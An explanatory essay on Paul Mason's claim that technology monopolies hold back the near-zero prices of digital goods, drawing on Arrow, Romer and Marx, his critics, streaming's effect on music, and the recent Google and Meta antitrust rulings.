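# Paul Mason on technology monopolies and the price of information

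## Why information goods are hard to price

The British journalist Paul Mason argues that songs, software, designs and other digital products could cost almost nothing, and that firms such as Apple, Google and Facebook use monopoly to keep prices up. He made this case in *PostCapitalism* (2015), where he treats monopoly as capitalism's defence against abundance, and has since extended it to the companies that build artificial intelligence. He draws on two papers from mainstream economics, one by Kenneth Arrow and one by Paul Romer, and on an older idea about where value comes from, which Karl Marx used.

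Mason came to the subject through journalism. According to the *Biography* on his website, he was deputy editor of Computer Weekly during the dotcom boom, then joined BBC Newsnight in 2001 and became its economics editor. He moved to Channel 4 News in 2013, where he later became economics editor, and went freelance in 2016 so that he could campaign openly in politics. He published *Clear Bright Future*, a defence of humanism, in 2019. He now writes a column for the magazine The New World and a newsletter, Conflict & Democracy, whose issues include *The artificial intelligence bubble, the debt crisis and the threat of war* (2025).

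### The first copy and the next one

An information good is a product made of information that people can copy digitally. Nearly all of its cost falls on the first copy. A band might spend £50,000 writing and recording an album, but each further copy costs only the storage and electricity needed to send a file, well under a penny. Economists call the cost of producing one more unit the marginal cost. A loaf of bread has a substantial marginal cost because the baker needs more flour and oven time for every loaf.

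If the band charges marginal cost, it never recovers its £50,000. To recover it, the band needs £5 each from 10,000 buyers or 5p each from a million. The break-even price therefore depends on how many people will buy the album, which nobody knows when the recording starts. At either price, some people who would have enjoyed the album go without it, although supplying them would have cost almost nothing.

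Supplying an album to one more person costs almost nothing because the album is non-rival: one person can use it without leaving less for anyone else. In a November 2025 column, *Artificial intelligence and the end of capitalism*, Mason contrasts information goods with a parking space and a cheeseburger. If someone has parked in the space or eaten the burger, nobody else can.

Sellers of non-rival goods therefore need a way to exclude people who haven't paid. Intellectual property rights, such as copyright and patents, let them do this legally by stopping others from copying or using an idea or work. Mason gives an example in the section of *PostCapitalism* headed *Info-Goods Change Everything*. He could quote Romer's paper on information for free, but had to pay $16.80 to download it from the academic library JSTOR. (It is now free on Romer's website.) The charge depended on artificial scarcity,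 which is scarcity that law, contract or technology creates in something people could otherwise copy without limit.

A firm can also keep rivals out without copyright. One way is through a network effect, in which a service becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. A messaging app is useless to its only user, so a newcomer struggles to attract people even if its app is better. A firm protected by copyright, a network effect or some other barrier may earn monopoly rent, which is income beyond what competition would allow. For example, cinemas ban food from outside, so part of what customers pay for popcorn is monopoly rent.

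The older idea is the labour theory of value, which Marx used. Under this theory, a good's value comes from the labour time needed to produce it, so a table that takes ten hours of work, including the work that went into the timber and tools, is worth twice as much as a chair that takes five. Copying a file takes next to no work, so it adds next to no value. In *Postcapitalism*, a 2016 review of Mason's book, David Parker explains that Mason turns to Marx because he thinks the standard theory, which explains price by what one more unit is worth to a buyer, cannot cope with abundance. That reason is doubtful, because Arrow reached a price of zero while working entirely within standard theory.

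### Arrow: paying for invention and using it

In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Arrow (1962) argued that competitive markets would not put the right amount of resources into producing knowledge, partly because information itself is hard to buy and sell.

If sending a piece of information costs nothing, he reasoned, the efficient arrangement is to give it free to everyone who can use it. This follows from the ordinary rule that price should equal marginal cost, which here is zero. But if an owner sells the information, the first buyer can reproduce it and undercut the seller. Buyers also cannot tell what the information is worth until they have it, and by then they no longer need to pay for it.

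Legal rights ease both difficulties without removing them, because employees who change firms take what they know with them, and using an invention usually reveals something about it. Arrow imagines a researcher who discovers, through elaborate tests, that a certain metal resists high heat. A second researcher who reads the result and tries chemically related metals is using the first discovery and should, in principle, pay for it. So should anyone who benefits from the second discovery, and so on. No workable patent law could cover all these uses, so real patent laws cover much less, and inventors earn less than their inventions are worth to others.

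When property rights do work, they create the opposite problem. Inventors in a free enterprise economy earn their living by turning inventions into property, and to the extent that they succeed, Arrow wrote, "there is an underutilization of the information". His model of a cost-saving invention can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose a competitive industry makes a product for £50 and sells it for £50, and buyers want 100 units minus one for every pound of the price, so they buy 50. An inventor then finds a way to make it for £40. She can charge manufacturers a royalty of at most £10 a unit, because above that they would go back to the old method. The price stays at £50, sales stay at 50, and she collects £500. If the method had been free to use, the price would have dropped to £40 and buyers would have taken 60. The ten unsold units are the underuse, because the people who would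 have bought them valued each at more than the £40 it would have cost to make.

In the same model, a protected monopolist gains less from an invention than an independent inventor or society would, a result that deserves more attention than Mason gives it. Suppose a single firm, safe from competitors, owns the industry and does the inventing. At a cost of £50 it sells 25 units at £75 and makes £625. At a cost of £40 it sells 30 at £70 and makes £900. The invention is therefore worth £275 to this firm, compared with £500 to the independent inventor and £550 to society if everyone could use the method freely. The figures depend on the example, but the ordering holds generally in Arrow's model because the monopolist was already profiting from the old method. Arrow allows that a monopoly may find it easier to keep its discoveries to itself, which would increase its gain from inventing. He also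 defines monopoly here by barriers to entry, and counts a firm with a temporary lead, open to challenge from the next innovator, as closer to the competitive case. His paper therefore distinguishes a patent on one invention from a monopoly over a whole industry, and only the patent pays an outside inventor.

Arrow expected a free enterprise economy to spend too little on research, even with patents, because research is risky, inventors capture only part of the benefit, and charging for their inventions reduces demand. He thought basic research would be the most underfunded, since it is mainly used in other people's research.

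Arrow concluded that the best allocation of resources to research would require funding from government or some other body not governed by profit and loss. He noted that universities, governments and private individuals already carried on most basic research, and that agriculture, medicine and aeronautics had long had public support. In an ideal socialist economy, he wrote, the inventor's reward would be completely separate from any charge to users. He added in a footnote that, according to two RAND colleagues, the Soviet Union already kept the two apart. He did not propose abolishing patents, and he spent several pages on the problems with public funding: how a government would know how much to spend, and how it would get value for money from contractors who recover their costs whatever they produce. The best answer he had to the first problem was to look at past rates of return and adjust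 spending. For the second, he wanted a wider variety of contracts, with individuals as well as firms, and a larger role for research institutes.

Mason takes up Arrow's point about underuse. Parker reports that Mason quotes Arrow's sentence in *PostCapitalism* and concludes that an economy which used information fully could have neither a free market nor absolute intellectual property rights. The conclusion about property rights is a fair deduction, because if stronger rights mean less use, full use requires giving up strong rights. The conclusion about the free market goes further than Arrow did, since a country could publish every design at public expense and still have a competitive market for bread. In his 2025 column, Mason makes a stronger claim, that Arrow showed the purpose of intellectual property is to create artificial scarcity. In Arrow's text, the purpose is to support invention,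 and scarcity is a drawback of doing so through property rights.

Yet a few lines later Mason says that society would have to reward the creators and should then treat their knowledge as a public good. This is very close to Arrow's own remedy, but Mason doesn't explain in the column who would set the reward, which is the question that troubled Arrow.

### Romer: why ideas need a price above marginal cost

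Nearly three decades later, Romer's *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990) built a theory of economic growth around the same peculiarity of information. Romer argued that economies grow largely because people find better instructions for combining raw materials. A hundred years earlier, the only visual use for iron oxide was as a pigment. By 1990, manufacturers were coating plastic tape with the same material to make video recordings. Romer also assumed that much of this improvement comes from people responding to market incentives, and that instructions, once worked out, can be reused at no further cost.

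Romer distinguished rivalry from excludability. Rivalry is a property of the good itself, while excludability, the owner's ability to stop others from using it, depends on technology and law. A design for a machine is non-rival. The ability to add is rival, because it belongs to a particular person who can't be in two places at once, and training a second person costs as much as training the first. Computer code is non-rival, but copyright or encryption can make it excludable. Romer argued that technology as a whole is non-rival and partly excludable. An inventor with a patent on a widget can stop others from selling widgets, but not from reading the patent and learning something useful for the design of a "wodget".

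From there he showed that ordinary competition, in which every firm takes the market price as given, cannot pay for ideas. His example is a computer disk drive. A firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time on the design, then builds a $10 million factory and hires 100 workers, who turn out 100,000 drives a year. To double output it needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but it doesn't need a second design. In symbols, if output F depends on non-rival ideas A and rival inputs X, then doubling X alone already doubles F:

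F(A, 2X) = 2F(A, X)

Therefore, if the firm pays its workers and the owners of its capital what their last unit of input adds to output, those payments use up all its revenue. If it sells the drives at marginal cost, the revenue covers wages and the interest on the factory but leaves nothing for the 10,000 hours.

So the firms in Romer's model charge more than marginal cost. Each one owns a permanent patent on its own design and sets its price at

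price = marginal cost ÷ (1 − α − β)

where α and β measure how much skilled and ordinary labour contribute to final output. If they add up to 0.6, the price is two and a half times marginal cost. That looks like a handsome monopoly profit, and year by year it is one. But anyone may enter the business of developing new designs, and competing firms bid up the price of each design until it equals everything the owner can expect to earn from it. The margin over marginal cost is then just enough to cover the interest on what the design cost. Over the life of the product nobody makes an excess profit, and the high price pays for the first copy.

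Romer found that the economy in his model does too little research, partly because later researchers learn from each design without paying its owner, and partly because the owner captures only a fraction of what the design adds to output. He recommended subsidies for research, or for education and training where a government can't direct people into research.

Mason takes from Romer the ideas that information goods are non-rival and that their markets depart from perfect competition. In *Info-Goods Change Everything* he explains both clearly, and concludes that monopoly is "the only way an industry can run" if it is built on information. He gives much less attention to the other half of Romer's argument, that a price above marginal cost pays for the next idea, although he grants in the 2025 column that information goods take capital and labour to create. His critics object that this cost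 undermines his forecast of falling prices.

Mason also credits Romer with a result that isn't in the paper, that markets in an information economy drive the marginal cost of certain goods towards zero and erode profits as they do so. The marginal cost in Romer's model is the cost of making physical equipment from a design, and it stays constant. When Romer considers what would happen if it fell, each new design brings in more net revenue, because the owner still has the patent and now has lower costs. Cheap copying hurts a seller's profits only if the seller loses control of the copies. That may well happen, and Mason has his own reasons for expecting it, but he can't derive it from Romer's model.

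Romer and Mason also describe different kinds of monopoly. Romer's model has many firms, each the only maker of one product, and none is dominant. Mason writes about Google as the only search company and Facebook as the only place to keep an online identity. Network effects and control of a platform are the important forces in monopolies on that scale, but neither Arrow's model nor Romer's includes them. Romer mentions that computers and communications networks make each other more useful, but leaves the subject for later work.

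## Mason's case that monopolies hold off abundance

In "The end of capitalism has begun", an extract from *PostCapitalism* published by the Guardian on 17 July 2015, Mason predicts that if the normal price mechanism prevails over time, the price of anything that costs almost nothing to copy, from a music track to the giant database behind an airliner, will fall towards zero. He repeats that condition in a later Social Europe article, *The new spirit of postcapitalism*, where costs fall "under conditions of free markets and competition". He expects Apple and Google to block the competition that would force them to cut their prices to nothing, and he calls the formation of giant technology monopolies the system's "defence mechanism".

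Mason's argument doesn't require anyone to have planned to hold off abundance. In *Entrevista a Paul Mason* (2018), an interview for the Spanish journal Papeles, he told José Bellver that economic laws operate regardless of what people intend or notice. Firms that can't stop others from copying the information they sell soon lose their customers to the copiers, while firms that can stop it survive and grow. After enough years, most of the large firms left will be monopolies, even if each only set out to stay in business.

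### One song at two prices

Suppose a song costs £10,000 to record and 1p to copy. At 99p, the price Mason quotes for a track on iTunes, each sale leaves 98p after copying. The seller recovers the recording cost after about 10,200 sales. After 20,000 sales, the seller has taken in £19,600 above copying costs, a surplus of £9,600.

Now suppose anyone may copy the song and sell it. A rival who charges 90p still clears 89p a copy and takes most of the customers, until someone else charges 50p, and then 10p. Nobody can go below 1p without losing money, so the price settles at about 1p. Each sale covers the copying but leaves nothing towards the £10,000 cost of the recording. The rivals can accept this because they never paid it.

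Competition pushes a song's price down to 1p only when rivals sell that same song. Thousands of different songs, each with its own copyright, can compete for listeners without any of their prices falling that far. Mason's prediction therefore applies to goods that rivals can copy legally, or illegally without much risk.

Mason writes in *Info-Goods Change Everything* that, whatever the record company spent on recording a song, he pays 99p "simply because it's unlawful to copy it for free". The law explains why the seller can charge 99p, but it doesn't settle whether the £9,600 is monopoly rent, because a record company may need the surplus on one hit to cover several songs that flopped.

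### How Apple, Google and Facebook keep their hold

Mason says Apple has two barriers against abundance, copyright and what he calls a walled garden built around it. The Mac, the iPod, the iPhone, iTunes and iCloud work together so smoothly, he argues, that obeying the law is easier than breaking it. He puts iTunes's share of global digital music sales at around 75 per cent. He also argues that supply and demand no longer set the price, because the supply of the Beatles' "Love Me Do" is infinite and the track costs 99p however many people want it.

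Mason adds that a single file on a server in Cupertino could supply everybody on earth, and that only copyright law and a small piece of code in the track prevent it. He therefore writes that "Apple's mission statement, properly expressed, is to prevent the abundance of music", a line Parker quotes from page 119 of the book. The line is satire, and some of the detail behind it was out of date by 2015. In 2009 Apple had removed copy protection from the songs it sold and replaced its single price with three. The law and the convenience of the store were enough to keep people paying.

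Google and Facebook don't charge their users, so they have no 99p price to defend. They sell advertising, which requires a large audience and detailed knowledge of it. Facebook keeps its audience through the network effect, and it can buy newcomers that start to attract users. Mason lists Facebook's purchase of Instagram under "predatory consolidation" in a short outline of his thesis in *Poscapitalismo. Guía para el futuro presente* (2018), a workbook for his events at the Reina Sofía museum in Madrid.

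Users also supply the knowledge. When people search, post and click, they leave a record of what they want and whom they know. The extract describes one business model for the whole industry, in which companies collect the data that people generate for free, push into parts of life that were not commercial before, mine the results for predictions, and keep anyone else from using them. Such data are non-rival, so a city's transport planners could use the same location records as Google without leaving Google any fewer. Mason therefore sees the underuse of information that Arrow described even in companies whose services are free. Apple makes its product artificially scarce, while Google and Facebook do this with their data.

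### Why Mason expects them to fail

In 2015 Mason wrote that these monopolies "cannot last". His reasons vary in strength, and the simplest is that the barriers don't fully prevent copying. Even if a seller encrypts a file or has the police arrest someone selling pirated DVDs in a car park, the information remains as easy to copy as before. Intellectual property rights also decay over time, and they depend on social pressure as much as on the courts.

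Another reason is that share prices rest on information whose value accountants have to guess. Mason cites a 2013 study for the SAS Institute that found no adequate way to calculate the cost of gathering data, its market value or the future income from it. A share price based on guesses could fall fast, but an asset that is hard to value could just as easily be worth more than investors think.

By 2018 Mason had added an argument about cheap money. He told Bellver that central banks had created $20 trillion to keep the world economy going, and that the excess was feeding technology businesses that could not sustain themselves. His examples were firms such as Uber, Airbnb and WeWork, which he described as loss-making rent-seekers that insert themselves between a business and its customers. The argument applies much better to these firms than to Google or Facebook, which were making large profits.

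Mason also appeals to history, saying in Huck's *Can young, smartphone-wielding revolutionaries build a postcapitalist world?* that monopolies "always fall apart". The article cites the falling market share of iTunes. A falling share shows that customers have gone elsewhere, but if they have gone to another company that rations access to the same songs, music is no more abundant than before.

When Bellver raised the writer Evgeny Morozov's darker view of the technology giants, Mason answered more carefully that the system could keep working as long as Facebook could buy any other company with its own shares, regulators stayed passive and society put up no resistance. He thought these conditions would not hold. If they did, the result would be "digital feudalism", and he warned in *Zerschlagt die digitalen Monopole!* (2018) ("Break up the digital monopolies!") that this could mean permanent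 dependence, even a kind of slavery. His claim that the system "cannot last" is therefore a political prediction, and he himself describes how it could prove wrong.

Mason cites Wikipedia as evidence that something other than another monopoly could take over. Volunteers write it and readers pay nothing, so a commercial publisher can't undercut it. According to the extract, it has abolished the encyclopedia business and deprives the advertising industry of an estimated $3 billion a year. Mason also points to technical standards. He told Bellver that a wi-fi router costs money but the wi-fi standard is free, and the staff of the hotel where they were talking relied on it every day.

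Wikipedia shows that people will produce a large and useful information good without wages or a price. In the song example, this is like donating the £10,000 as well as the copies. It is less clear how far this can spread, because a jet engine can't be split, as an encyclopedia can, into millions of small jobs that someone can do in an evening. Mason told Vice that at some point the Wikipedias of this world would be as big as the Facebooks, but this forecast is hard to test because it has no date.

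### Marx and the machine that costs nothing

Mason extends his argument from an encyclopedia to a whole economy using Marx's "Fragment on Machines", a passage in the notebooks known as the *Grundrisse*. Marx wrote it in London in February 1858, and it stayed unpublished until the mid-twentieth century. He imagines an economy in which machines do most of the producing and people supervise them. The output of such machines depends less on the labour that went into building them than on what society knows. A steam locomotive, for instance, relies on generations of discoveries about heat, metal and pressure.

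Mason applies Marx's term "general intellect", meaning social knowledge as a productive force, to networked information. He told Bellver that when someone corrects a fault in a computer program, everyone benefits the next morning. The engine maker Pratt & Whitney monitors its jet engines in real time, so when it foresees a failure in one model, mechanics can repair every engine of that type. Mason claims that private property can't contain this kind of knowledge, and that the central conflict in such an economy is over who controls it, rather than between wages and profits, as earlier Marxists thought. He knows that many Marxist scholars prefer *Capital* to the *Grundrisse* on these questions, but says he prefers the *Grundrisse*.

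The labour theory of value links this argument to prices. Under the theory, a machine gradually passes on the labour time spent building it to the goods it makes, until it wears out. Suppose a sewing machine takes 1,000 hours to build and makes 10,000 shirts before it breaks. It adds six minutes of labour to each shirt. If the cloth took half an hour and the sewing takes an hour, the shirt is worth an hour and thirty-six minutes of labour.

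The Fragment ends with an ideal machine that costs nothing and lasts forever. It would add nothing to the shirt's value, which would drop to an hour and a half. Mason argues that software is such a machine, because copying it takes no work and it never wears out. Software is also a growing part of most machines, so its falling value lowers the value of the physical goods they make. Rob Lucas, in *The Free Machine*, a review in New Left Review, calls this argument one of the most original parts of the book. If the cloth mill also gets free machines, the half hour for cloth shrinks too. Mason includes a simple model in which the effect spreads through the economy until even labour and raw materials cost less. But the hour of sewing remains until a machine does that as well, so the shirt can get steadily cheaper and still be far from free.

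In Marx's theory profit comes from labour, so it is in danger too. If someone works eight hours for wages that buy five hours' worth of goods, the employer gains three hours' worth. A process with no workers yields no such gain. Mason therefore concludes that an economy based on information "cannot be a capitalist economy" (p. 175, quoted by Parker).

Cotton mills and railways also made goods cheaper, and capitalism moved on to new industries. Mason accepts this and explains it with the Soviet economist Nikolai Kondratieff's idea that capitalism developed in waves of about fifty years. Mason adds that, at the end of each wave, workers resisted wage cuts and so pushed employers to adopt new technologies. In the 1980s that resistance collapsed, and employers could survive on cheap labour instead. He also thinks that, because of information, capitalism can no longer escape by moving to new industries.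 Lucas reports that Mason expects prices in biotechnology, nanotechnology and whatever comes next to fall towards zero in the same way.

### His remedies

Mason wants governments to help prices fall. According to Lucas, the book's main proposals include breaking up the technology monopolies or taking them into social ownership, and creating a "wiki-state" that supports co-operatives and collaborative production. Mason also proposes a basic income of £6,000 a year and a minimum wage of £18,000, so that people can work less and refuse pointless jobs.

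The basic income is also one answer to the problem of the song, since musicians who can live without selling recordings may be willing to give them away. Mason told Bellver that with free health care, education and transport, and an affordable home, he would happily spend the rest of his life writing novels. This approach would probably work better for novels than for films or new medicines, which need expensive equipment and hundreds of people.

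In Nesta's *Paul Mason on post-capitalism and human rights in the digital age*, Mason said that Facebook, Google, Amazon, Samsung and Apple compete only at the edges of their sectors. He wanted people to use existing competition law, and to ask the states that regulate these companies why they had allowed the monopolies. Break-up would follow once a government found the courage. He asked Bellver why there was only one Facebook when there could be ten, and why the European Commission did nothing about it. Enforced competition, he said, would collapse the price of much of what Google, Amazon and Facebook sell. The headline on the interview omits "much of". The qualification matters, if only because many of the goods Amazon delivers are expensive to make. In CCCB Lab's *Paul Mason* he is blunter, and says that with ten Facebooks both the "super-profits" and the price of the product would collapse.

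Ten Facebooks would probably make advertising cheaper, though for a different reason from the one that applies to songs. Advertising space is rival, because someone looking at an advert for cars isn't looking at one for shoes. Competition would push the price of that space towards the cost of attracting the viewer, so profits could collapse while the price stayed well above zero. The ten companies would also need to exchange messages, as email providers do, or each user would lose touch with most of their friends. Mason is enthusiastic about free common standards, which suggest a solution, but he doesn't apply them to Facebook in his answer to Bellver.

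Breaking up Apple would lower the price of a song even less. The copyright usually belongs to a record company, so ten competing music shops would all have to pay that company, and competition would reduce only the shops' share of the 99p. Governments would have to weaken copyright itself to bring the price near 1p. Mason proposes this in his outline, through shorter copyright terms, limits on information property rights and more open-source work. He assigns these changes to the World Trade Organization, whose rules protect intellectual property across borders.

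Mason treats data separately and argues that it should become a public good. His model is Barcelona, where the mayor, Ada Colau, and her technology chief, Francesca Bria, had applied the principle to data the city produced. For personal data, he suggested to Bellver that a public body independent of the state could hold each person's basic records and let them grant or withdraw access in real time. He had little faith in the way companies then obtained consent. The European Union had just introduced its data protection regulation, GDPR, and he said Facebook's users signed away their new rights with one click the first time they logged in.

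Mason allows a hundred years or more for the whole transition. In his outline, he measures progress by how many hours of labour move from the market and the state into unpaid, co-operative work.

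## Do prices fall to zero, and do the monopolies last?

Mason's critics mostly accept that copying a file costs next to nothing. They disagree with him about whether prices must fall too, and about how long companies such as Apple, Google and Facebook can keep them from falling.

### Who pays for the first copy

The simplest objection is that someone has to pay for the original. Mason concedes this cost in the Guardian extract, which ZNetwork reposted. Cory Doctorow, a novelist who reviewed the book for the website Boing Boing in 2015, tries to show that it comes to nothing per copy. He lists what goes into one of his own books, including his labour, the farmers who feed him and the miners who dig up metals for his laptop, then divides the total by the infinite number of copies that people could make.

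Doctorow should divide the cost by the number of copies people actually make, because copies that are never made bring in no money. If 20,000 people want the song that costs £10,000 to record, the recording cost is 50p each, however many more files the internet could carry. Rival copiers may still push the price down to 1p, as Mason predicts, but then the next song may never get recorded. Stephen Beer, reviewing the book for Progressive Britain, complains that Mason leaves out incentives altogether. Beer thinks they help explain why even Wikipedia has to fight to keep its model working.

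In his November 2025 column for The New World, Mason proposes rewarding creators and then treating their work as a public good. The French state did this in 1839, when it gave Louis Daguerre a pension for life in return for his method of taking photographs, and published the method for anyone to use. It could do so because Daguerre already had pictures to show, whereas a band with an unrecorded album does not yet have any work to judge, and most albums flop. If the reward comes before the recording, an official has to pick the bands, and if it comes afterwards, someone has to lend the £10,000 and bear the risk.

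Mason does not say who would set the reward or who would pay it, only that it should be smaller than the sums now going around in the United States. The economist Michael Kremer made a more definite proposal in 1998. Governments would auction each patent to learn its value, pay the inventor more than the winning bid, and release the invention. To give bidders a reason to bid honestly, the government would sell a few of the patents to the winners. Each country would still have a reason to wait for another to pay, because if France pays for a new drug and publishes the formula, Britain gets it for nothing. Photographers in England, however, had to pay for Daguerre's process, because his agent had taken out an English patent days before the French release.

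Mason gives another precedent in the 2015 extract, writing that around the Second World War the American government decreed that firms should profit from production and never from patents. That rule suits products that still have to be built, such as jet engines, much better than it suits songs.

Most of what people buy is closer to the jet engine. Dave O'Farrell, in *Paul Mason, PostCapitalism*, points out that nobody can eat food grown on FarmVille, an online farming game, and that even a free program needs hardware to run on. A review in The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, discusses Mason's claim that information will push prices toward zero in space travel too. A rocket needs a great deal of energy to leave the atmosphere, and copying files doesn't make energy free. Better software can reduce the fuel a rocket burns, so Mason is right that information makes physical goods cheaper, but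 it doesn't bring their price close to zero.

### Whether cheap goods destroy profit

Mason expects falling prices to destroy profit as well, and here Lucas has a strong objection. Cheap software lowers employers' costs too, so it might increase their profits. Marx measured the rate of profit by comparing the unpaid labour in a product with everything the employer pays for:

rate of profit = unpaid labour ÷ (machines and materials + wages)

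Suppose someone works eight hours, five of which cover the wage, and uses up seven hours' worth of machines and materials. The rate of profit is 3 ÷ (7 + 5), or 25 per cent. Then suppose free software cuts the machines and materials to four hours, and cheaper goods let four hours of work cover the same standard of living. The rate rises to 4 ÷ (4 + 4), or 50 per cent. Total profit may still shrink if firms employ fewer people, but it disappears only when nobody works. Lucas therefore asks whether capitalism might keep declining without ever ending.

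Lucas also asks how anyone could tell that information is slowing growth. Companies paying out profits instead of investing them, ageing populations and the shift to services could also slow growth. Mason says that a growing share of production happens outside the market, where nobody measures it. Lucas replies that, if so, nobody can compare its effect with those of the other possible causes.

*Paul Mason's Postcapitalism* (Boffy's Blog, 2018), a chapter-by-chapter discussion of the book, argues that capitalists have always used knowledge without paying for it. A Victorian mill owner paid for the steam engine and the coal, but not for the fact that steam expands when heated. Free knowledge did those owners no harm. Mason would presumably answer that with software, the machine itself is free as well. That is a real difference, but it applies only to the part of the machine that consists of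 code.

Christian Fuchs, in *Henryk Grossmann 2.0*, argues that Mason misreads Marx's "Fragment on Machines". Marx does write there that labour time must cease to be the measure of wealth, but Fuchs points out that Marx is describing a society in which workers have already taken control of their surplus labour. On this reading, value stops depending on labour after capitalism ends, so that change can't be what ends capitalism. Fuchs's reading of Marx is more accurate than Mason's, but Mason could still be right about software.

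The title of Fuchs's review refers to Henryk Grossmann, a Marxist economist who in 1929 extended a colleague's four-year calculation to 35 years and found that capitalism broke down at the end. Fuchs objects that Grossmann kept the ratio of unpaid to paid labour constant. In the example above, profit recovers partly because that ratio rises from three-fifths to one. Fuchs thinks Mason repeats Grossmann's mistake of treating something that depends on political struggle as automatic.

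Fuchs's more practical argument is that information goods keep needing work. Software companies issue updates and new versions, and they employ people to help customers. He reports that people in information technology and related services in Germany worked 765 million hours in 2000 and 1.069 billion in 2010, an increase of 40 per cent. Those hours don't contradict Mason's claim that each copy takes almost no labour, since a growing industry can employ more people while the labour in each copy shrinks. They do suggest that sellers could survive by continuing to issue updates, because pirates can't copy an update before it exists.

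Fuchs also cites annual profits from the 2015 Forbes list, which were $44.5 billion for Apple, $20.7 billion for Microsoft and $13.7 billion for Google. He attributes these profits to labour, including the paid work of engineers in India and assembly workers at Foxconn in China, and the unpaid time that users spend looking at advertisements. He says Mason treats the advertising business as minor. Mason can explain the same profits as monopoly rent, so the figures are consistent with both explanations. Counting time spent on Facebook as labour also makes Fuchs's theory hard to test, because almost any profitable business takes up somebody's time.

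Fuchs also groups Mason with Antonio Negri and other Marxists who think labour time no longer determines value. Peter Green had criticised another reviewer, Joseph Choonara, for doing the same. Green is right that Mason's position differs from theirs, because Mason thinks the labour theory of value still holds.

### New things to sell

Branko Milanovic, in *Will there be Postcapitalism?*, finds most of Mason's case persuasive. As Milanovic summarizes it, capitalists try to escape zero profits by forming monopolies, by using the state to protect intellectual property more strictly, or by continually finding new things to sell, such as a night in a spare room. Mason thinks all three will fail. He argues that an economy of monopolies would stop advancing technically, and that property rights in information are getting harder to enforce.

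Mason believes people will accept only so many new things being put up for sale. Turning everyday life into a market would require parents to charge each other a penny for pushing a child on a swing, and the authorities to punish an unpaid kiss as they once punished poaching.

Milanovic disagrees about this limit. He argues that companies don't have to force markets into private life because people bring them in willingly. Long experience of capitalism has taught them to put a price on their time and even their feelings. He expects that if every factory closed and all production moved into the home, neighbours would charge for watching each other's children and the economy would still be capitalist. He also doubts that free work is as free as it looks. People write code or blog posts for nothing to get noticed, and the attention later brings in money. Milanovic suggests that Mason may have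 written his book for free, but that its success will earn him fees for whatever he says next.

This explains a good deal of free software, though it fits Wikipedia less well, since many of its editors use pseudonyms and can't easily profit from their reputation. Milanovic's predictions about family life are also guesses. But his argument requires only enough new markets to replace the profits that cheap copying destroys, even if neighbours never charge for babysitting. Lucas thinks the hours people give freely to software are tiny compared with the paid hours that go into companies' own algorithms.

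What later happened to Uber and Airbnb mostly supports Milanovic. Mason thought cheap money was keeping Uber, Airbnb and WeWork alive, and in 2018 he told Bellver that Uber and Airbnb would practically vanish if regulators defended the public. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and 2023. WeWork filed for bankruptcy in November 2023, but Airbnb reported its first full-year profit for 2022, and Uber its first annual operating profit as a public company for 2023.

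### What streaming did to the price of a song

Recorded music is a good test of the other two escape routes because, when Mason's book came out in the summer of 2015, it looked like the industry that copying had damaged most. According to the IFPI, the record companies' international trade body, worldwide revenue fell for most of the fifteen years after 1999 and reached its low point in 2014.

Recorded music revenue more than doubled after 2014, reaching $29.6 billion in 2024. Streaming brought in about 69 per cent of that, and 752 million people used paid subscriptions. Adjusted for inflation, revenue was still well below its 1999 peak, so cheap copying did lasting damage. But the income from copyright survived, though anyone extending the trend from 1999 to 2014 would have expected it to disappear.

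O'Farrell had predicted this in his review of the book. The industry had obtained laws against piracy and found a way to charge for streaming, and the legal services were easier to use than the illegal ones. Mason joked that Apple's mission was to prevent the abundance of music, but on 30 June 2015, a month before his publication date, Apple launched a streaming service that gave subscribers access to about 30 million songs for $9.99 a month.

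Streaming has cut the price of one more play to zero, as Mason said it would, but not the price of a subscription, which he expected to fall with it. Someone who pays £12 a month and plays 600 songs pays an average of 2p a song, but nothing extra for the 601st. Spotify charged Americans $9.99 a month from 2011 until 2023, when it raised the price to $10.99, and a year later it raised it again to $11.99.

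A subscription also removes most of the waste that worried Arrow. Subscribers never have to forgo a song because of its price, and those who won't pay can often listen with advertisements. But the services still control access to an abundant supply of songs. Music, at least, fits the general point made by a reviewer for the LSE, who wrote that capitalism has always created scarcity where there was material abundance and asked why information should be any different.

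Apple's position was as fragile as Mason thought. Streaming replaced the downloads that iTunes had dominated, and Spotify became the largest streaming service. But the record companies kept their hold on the music because they owned the copyrights, and they began collecting from Spotify as well. This is a serious problem for the theory that intellectual property will decay.

### Google and Facebook in court

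Google's hold on search has lasted. In August 2024 the American judge Amit Mehta ruled that the company had protected it in breach of antitrust law by paying phone makers, browser companies and mobile networks to make its search engine the default. Google handled about 90 per cent of American searches, and in 2021 it spent $26.3 billion on such payments. Payments that large suggest that Google fears losing customers, as Mason would expect, but its ability to afford them every year suggests that it isn't about to collapse.

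The government asked Mehta to make Google sell its Chrome browser. He refused in September 2025 and allowed the payments to continue as long as the contracts weren't exclusive. He reasoned in part that AI chatbots had begun to compete with search. But he ordered Google to share some of its search index and data on users' behaviour with qualified competitors. That order comes closer to Mason's wish to make data a public good than a sale of Chrome would have. Google appealed in January 2026, and the Justice Department and a group of states appealed in February.

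The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law alongside the Justice Department, sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, in 2020 to undo its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. Meta won in November 2025, when Judge James Boasberg ruled that the commission had failed to prove that Meta still had a monopoly, whether or not it had one when it bought the two companies. The commission appealed in January 2026.

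Boasberg's reasons matter more to Mason's argument than the result. Americans were spending only 17 per cent of their time on Facebook looking at posts from friends, and 7 per cent on Instagram. They spent much of the rest watching short videos, which they could just as well do on TikTok or YouTube. Mason had used the network effect to explain why there was one Facebook when there could be ten. TikTok got around it by showing people videos from strangers, so new users didn't need friends there.

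Facebook was therefore easier to challenge than Mason's critics might have supposed, but the challenge didn't have the result he expected. TikTok is a commercial company that sells advertising, and YouTube belongs to Google. Meta's annual profit rose from under $4 billion in 2015 to $62 billion in 2024, and Google's parent, Alphabet, made $100 billion in 2024, about seven times the figure Fuchs had quoted. Mason never said when the monopolies would fall, so these profits don't strictly refute him, but after a decade his claim that they "cannot last" needs either a date or a better reason.

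### Mason's later account of his prediction

In his October 2025 newsletter, Mason says he had predicted that information technology would either produce an "ultra-monopolised capitalism" that severely weakened the rest of the private sector or, where people defeated monopoly and rent-seeking, allow pockets of non-profit business run on collaboration and sharing to begin to appear.

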